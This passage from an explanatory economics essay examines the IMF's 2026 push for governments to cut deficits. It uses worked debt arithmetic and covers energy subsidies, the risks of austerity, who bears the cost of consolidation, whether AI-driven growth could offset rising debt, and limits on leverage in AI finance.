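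The IMF told emerging economies to make their public finances less vulnerable and manage their debt better. Vamvakidis and Wu add that these countries should rebuild their reserves while money is still easy to raise. Suppose a country has to repay $2 billion in a year. If it sold a 10-year bond now at 7 percent and kept the money in safe assets at 4.5 percent until then, it would lose $50 million on the difference. If it waited and investors then demanded 10 percent, it would pay an extra $60 million every year for ten years. Selling early insures the country against that increase, and costs little while spreads are narrow.

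For low-income countries, the IMF recommends stronger tax systems and more efficient spending. For example, a country that collects 13 percent of GDP in tax and spends 2 percent of GDP on interest has 11 percent left for everything else. If it collected 16 percent, it would have 14 percent left, over a quarter more, without borrowing. But raising tax revenue that much usually takes many years.

The IMF also thinks governments can get more growth from the money they already raise and spend. In October 2025 it found that moving public spending towards infrastructure, education, health and research could raise output considerably in the long run, even if total spending stayed the same. This year's Fiscal Monitor makes a similar case for taxes that distort people's decisions less. Many countries distort companies' decisions by letting them deduct interest from their taxable profits, but not the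 returns they pay to shareholders. This encourages companies to borrow, including those that build data centres.

### The size of the effort

Governments would have to cut primary deficits by 0.7 percent of world GDP, or roughly $800 billion, to hold the global debt ratio steady in 2026. They would need a further adjustment of similar size later, for a total of about 1.4 percent of GDP. That fits the IMF's April projection, in which the ratio rises by 7 points in the five years to 2031, an average of 1.4 points a year.

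An adjustment of this size would stop the debt ratio from rising but wouldn't restore any of the fiscal space governments have lost, except by reassuring investors. Lowering the ratio by 5 percentage points over five years would take about another 1 percent of GDP a year.

The effort would also be very uneven across countries. In the April projections, the US debt ratio rises by an average of 3.3 percentage points a year until 2031 and China's by 4 points. To prevent these increases, the United States would have to reduce its deficit by roughly $1 trillion a year and China by about $800 billion. Together, these cuts are larger than the whole global adjustment, although some other countries also need to act.

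Georgieva said in Bangkok that China needs to spend more, the United States to save more and Europe to invest more, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *IMF urges action on debt as borrowing costs rise* (2026). Valdes told Xinhua that China is less vulnerable than other countries with similar debt because its government pays low interest rates and owns many assets, some of which it could sell quickly. He added that its people save a lot and that it restricts how much money investors can move abroad. He still wants China to spend carefully, in ways that support its shift towards consumption. The call for fiscal consolidation, meaning spending cuts or tax rises that reduce the deficit and the debt ratio, is therefore aimed mainly at the United States.

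### Does waiting make it worse?

The IMF says that the longer governments wait, the larger the adjustment they will need. The size of the increase depends on how investors respond. Suppose a government owes 100 percent of GDP, pays 5 percent interest and has a primary deficit of 2 percent of GDP, while nominal GDP grows by 4 percent a year. It needs a primary surplus of about 1 percent of GDP to hold its debt ratio steady, so it has to improve its primary balance by about 3 percent of GDP. If it does nothing for five years, its debt ratio rises to 115 percent.

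| | Debt ratio | Average interest rate | Budget improvement needed, percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts now | 100% | 5.0% | 3.0 |
| Waits five years, interest rate unchanged | 115% | 5.0% | 3.1 |
| Waits five years, usual rise in yields | 115% | 5.5% | 3.6 |
| Waits five years, yields react three times as strongly | 115% | 6.4% | 4.6 |

The third row uses the common estimate that yields rise by about 0.03 percentage points each time debt grows by 1% of GDP. The last two rows assume that the government has refinanced all its debt at the higher yields.

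If interest rates don't change, waiting hardly increases the adjustment. In countries where growth still exceeds the interest rate, waiting even reduces it slightly. The IMF's claim is convincing only if more debt also pushes up yields. The evidence suggests that it does, but not how strongly. Waiting also leaves the government with 15 percentage points of GDP less fiscal space. To bring debt back to 100 percent of GDP within ten years, it would need to find another 1.5 percent of GDP a year.

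Valdes says in Morningstar's *IMF Urges Major Economies to Consolidate Budgets, Before Markets Force Them To* (2026) that debt's "tipping points are unknown" but that the risk of reaching one grows the longer countries wait. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it doesn't show whether a finance minister should act this year or in three years.

### Energy subsidies

The quickest saving the IMF recommends is to reduce the subsidies and tax cuts that hold down energy prices. These measures cost about 0.5 percent of GDP. Valdes told Xinhua that they would cost 1 to 1.5 percent if governments shielded consumers from the entire rise in oil prices.

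Ending all of this help would cover about 70 percent of the 2026 adjustment. It would add little to the later adjustment, because governments would presumably have ended most of the subsidies anyway once oil became cheaper.

Valdes prefers giving cash to people who need it. If higher fuel prices cost each of a country's 10 million households $600 a year, a subsidy that cancels the increase would cost the government $6 billion. Paying $600 to each of the poorest 3 million households would cost $1.8 billion. Those households would be as well off on average as before, but fuel would still cost more, so they would have a reason to use less.

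Subsidies also hurt other countries. If the world's oil supply falls by 5 percent, the world has to use 5 percent less. If countries that use half the oil cap their prices and consume as much as before, the rest have to use 10 percent less, and the world price rises until they do. "Energy needs to be more expensive for everybody," Valdes said in the spring, according to The Standard's *IMF cautions countries against broad fuel subsidies*.

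Cash transfers are better than fuel subsidies in theory, but they require a government to know who is poor and how to pay them. Many low-income countries lack these records, but they can introduce a fuel subsidy very quickly.

### What officials said in Bangkok

IMF officials had asked for lower deficits many times before. In October 2025 Vitor Gaspar, then head of the Fiscal Affairs Department, said that "the time to prepare is now" (quoted in Syed, 2025, *IMF Fiscal Monitor in an era of multilateral rupture*). A year later, his successor Valdes said that the IMF had "dialed up the urgency" because conditions had changed, AsiaOne reports. Yields had by then risen, as the IMF had long warned they might.

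Georgieva told governments to "make urgent repairs to the fiscal house before the cracks widen". In her speech to the governors, she compared the world economy to a boat that is harder to steer because it carries a heavy load of public debt, according to Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026). Euronews' *IMF signals austerity is back* (2026) read her remarks from the week before the meetings as a sign that austerity was returning.

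The International Monetary and Financial Committee, which steers the IMF on behalf of its member countries, gave the official response on 17 October. Its chair, the Saudi finance minister Mohammed Al-Jadaan, said there was "no room for complacency" and that governments should rebuild their buffers (Shalal, Lawder and Strupczewski, 2026, *IMFC chair says global economy resilient; delegates walk out on Russian official*). Nearly half the delegates had walked out while Russia's finance minister was speaking, but Al-Jadaan said all members had agreed to his statement.

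That statement links AI and government bonds much as the IMF's staff do. It warns that rising yields in major economies and the uncertain impact of "advanced intelligence technologies" could amplify financial weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, ‘advanced intelligence’ risks* (2026). The wording followed a dispute in which the United States wanted the statement to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name. The final version doesn't use the term "artificial intelligence".

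Members also agreed to support poorer countries that carry out reforms and deal with their debt problems. But a general call to rebuild buffers doesn't commit any large economy to a particular budget. *Statement from U.S. Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent* emphasised growth and began with American support for a "pro-growth agenda".

### What large economies had already decided

Valdes told Reuters before the meetings that most countries were looking to spend more, AsiaOne reports. Three large economies were starting from very different positions, as their 2025 decisions show.

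The United States was moving away from the IMF's advice. In July 2025 Congress passed tax cuts that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), its independent budget adviser, expected to add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, not counting interest. In February 2026 the CBO projected that federal deficits would average about 6 percent of GDP over the next decade. Bessent had earlier set a goal of 3 percent by 2028.

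Germany also decided to borrow much more. In March 2025 it loosened its constitutional limit on borrowing to pay for defence and created a €500 billion infrastructure fund. This is consistent with the IMF's advice, because German public debt is only about two-thirds of GDP and the IMF wants Europe to invest more. But it still means investors have to buy more German bonds.

Britain's budget of November 2025 came closer to what the IMF wants. It included tax rises worth £26 billion a year by 2029–30, within a five-year plan that an independent office had checked. Its weakness is that the largest measure starts only in 2028, and a later government could cancel it. That measure extends a freeze on the incomes at which people start to pay tax or move to a higher rate.

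Among smaller economies, Romania is making large cuts to its deficit. The deficit for the first ten months of the year fell from 5.64 percent of GDP in 2025 to 3.92 percent in 2026, according to ACTMedia's *Ministry releases Report on State of Public Finances, covering three key areas* (2026). The finance minister says the country is about halfway to a deficit of 3 percent. Romania had little choice, since its deficit had exceeded 9 percent of GDP in 2024 and its credit rating was close to falling below investment grade.

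### Could cuts cause a slump?

When a government spends less or taxes more, companies and households lose income and spend less in turn. A smaller economy also makes the debt ratio higher. Suppose a government with debt of 100 percent of GDP cuts its spending by 1 percent of GDP:

- If GDP falls by 0.5 percent, the government loses about 0.2 percent of GDP in tax, so it saves 0.8 percent. The smaller economy raises the debt ratio by 0.5 points. After a year, the ratio is 0.3 points lower than it would have been.
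- If GDP falls by 1 percent, the government saves only 0.6 percent, and the smaller economy raises the ratio by 1 point. The ratio is 0.4 points higher.

Critics can cite the IMF's own research. In 2013 its chief economist, Olivier Blanchard, and his colleague Daniel Leigh found that forecasters had badly underestimated how much budget cuts would slow European economies after the financial crisis. In 2023 the IMF found that past consolidations had, on average, hardly changed debt ratios.

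The best reply is that conditions have changed since the European cuts. Central banks had interest rates near zero then and couldn't cut them much further to make up for lower government spending. Today they are worried about inflation and considering rate rises. Smaller deficits would reduce demand and make some of those rises unnecessary, which would help companies and indebted households. Valdes also says there is "no general need for additional fiscal support", which seems right with the world economy growing by 3.1 percent.

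The objection is strong against sudden cuts, and against cuts in many countries at once, because each country then also loses exports. It is weaker against measures that a government passes now and phases in over several years, because the government could postpone them if an AI correction came in the meantime. But investors know this, so a plan that is easy to postpone may do little to lower yields today. The IMF's call for "credible" plans doesn't resolve this dilemma.

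### Who would pay

Cuts in benefits and public services hurt poorer people more, because poorer people depend on them for more of what they live on. A household with an income of $20,000 loses 2.5 percent of it if its benefits fall by $500 a year. IMF economists found that consolidation in 17 rich countries between 1978 and 2009 usually increased inequality and long-term unemployment, and that spending cuts did so more than tax rises.

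Discussing energy prices, inflation and debt in September, Georgieva said, "We should prepare for people being more unhappy. Maybe on the street." The World Socialist Web Site's *IMF meets amid sovereign debt build-up* (2026) quotes her and adds that large protests were already taking place in France and Spain. Syed, writing for the Third World Network, a group that campaigns on behalf of developing countries, argues that the IMF's talk of scarcity and efficiency hides the politics of fiscal space. Someone has to decide whose taxes rise and whose services shrink, and that decision can be unfair even if it is described as efficient.

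The IMF can answer that its advice leaves this choice open. Cutting fuel subsidies and paying part of the savings to poor households reduces both the deficit and poverty, since richer people usually buy more fuel. Governments can also raise taxes on people who can afford them. And large deficits don't necessarily protect the poor. The CBO estimated that the US law of 2025 would increase the deficit while making the poorest tenth of households about $1,200 a year worse off, mainly through cuts in health and food programmes, and the richest tenth about $13,600 a year better off.

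Waiting until investors force a government to cut its deficit is probably worse for poor people than cutting it early. Greece lost access to bond markets in 2010 and had to cut pensions and wages during a deep recession, with little time to decide who could best bear the cuts. Unemployment passed 27 percent. But Greece's experience supports early deficit cuts only in countries actually at risk of losing access to markets, and the United States is far from that point.

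### Could AI pay off the debt?

Faster growth is the least painful way to reduce a debt ratio. The US federal government's debt to investors fell from almost half of GDP in the mid-1990s to about a third in 2001, helped by a boom in computers and the internet, tax rises and lower defence spending. According to The Express Tribune, the IMF noted in January 2026 that the AI boom was raising similar hopes of higher productivity.

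Estimates made in 2025 suggest that AI would slow the rise in the US debt ratio but not stop it. With debt at 126 percent of GDP, one extra percentage point of growth lowers the ratio by about 1.2 points a year. To cancel the projected rise of 3.3 points a year, AI would have to add almost 3 points to growth every year, if taxes and spending kept pace with GDP. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expected AI to add at most 0.2 points a year, peaking in the early 2030s. It estimated that AI would reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over ten years, or about 2 percent of the total. OECD economists expected AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in countries such as the United States, but even 1.3 points would offset less than half of the projected rise.

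AI has improved a great deal since then, so these estimates may be too low. But growth from AI could also raise interest rates, and Dabla-Norris and Valdes think the expectation of that growth already has. Companies borrow more to invest, and people who expect to be richer save less. In simple models of economic growth, one extra percentage point of growth raises interest rates by about one point.

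Suppose growth and yields both rise by one percentage point, and a government with debt of 100 percent of GDP refinances a fifth of it each year. In the first year, higher growth lowers the debt ratio by about 1 point and higher interest adds back 0.2 points, for a net gain of 0.8 points. As the government refinances more of its debt at the higher rate, the annual gain shrinks to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 points, then to zero in the fifth year, for a total of about 2 points. If yields rose by only half a point, the government would still gain about half a point a year after refinancing all its debt.

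The effect on the budget also depends on who earns the extra income. Most governments tax wages more heavily than profits, so they would collect less from a boom that mainly enriched shareholders. If many workers lost their jobs, spending on benefits would rise too. Some other spending grows with the economy; new US pensions, for example, rise with average wages.

AI could still raise growth by more than expected and solve much of the debt problem. But a government that relies on this would be in the worst position if AI disappointed investors, because it would lose the growth it had counted on just when it needed to borrow more.

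### Limits on borrowing by investors and banks

According to Geng and Liu, the IMF's stability report also recommends more resilience, transparency and preparation. Vamvakidis and Wu want sustainable debt, stronger cyber defences, and limits on leverage and liquidity mismatches in AI finance, private credit and other nonbank finance. A liquidity mismatch arises when a fund has promised to pay out money faster than it can sell its assets.

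The extra capital that the IMF wants banks to hold against loans to these sectors would reduce the damage an AI correction does to the rest of the economy. Suppose a bank has lent $10 billion to AI companies and must hold capital worth 7 percent of that, or $700 million. If it loses $800 million on the loans, it has to use capital meant for its other business, and it may lend less to everyone. If the requirement were 10 percent, the bank would hold $1 billion against the loans and have $200 million left after the loss.

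Concentration limits also reduce how much banks can lose on loans to AI companies. A bank with $60 billion of capital that has lent $30 billion to AI companies loses a quarter of its capital if half of that money is never repaid. If regulators had capped such loans at $15 billion, it would lose an eighth.

Limits on leverage in the bond market would make a rise in yields less likely to become disorderly. In the earlier basis-trade example, the hedge fund borrows the full price of its $1 billion of Treasuries and puts up only $20 million of its own money. If regulators capped repo loans against those bonds at $980 million, the fund would have to put up $40 million, and it could survive a larger loss before it had to sell. Its yearly return on its own money would drop from 15 to about 10 percent, so it would probably do less of the trade. The drawback is that yields might be slightly higher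 on ordinary days.

Smaller liquidity mismatches would reduce forced sales, which can spread losses between AI shares and bonds. To reduce its mismatch, a private credit fund could require six months' notice for withdrawals or hold more cash to cover the loans it has promised to make on demand.

Lower government deficits would slow the growth of public debt. If they also brought yields down, they would support AI share prices by lowering the rate at which investors discount future profits. The World Socialist Web Site reports that Dan Ivascyn, PIMCO's chief investment officer, thinks a US 10-year yield of 5.5 percent or more would cause noticeable weakness in share and credit markets. In early December, the yield was less than half a percentage point below that level.

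However, the limits on banks could make AI companies compete more with governments for investors. If bank loans become scarcer or more expensive, the strongest AI companies can sell more bonds instead, and they would sell them to the same insurers and pension funds that governments rely on to buy their bonds.
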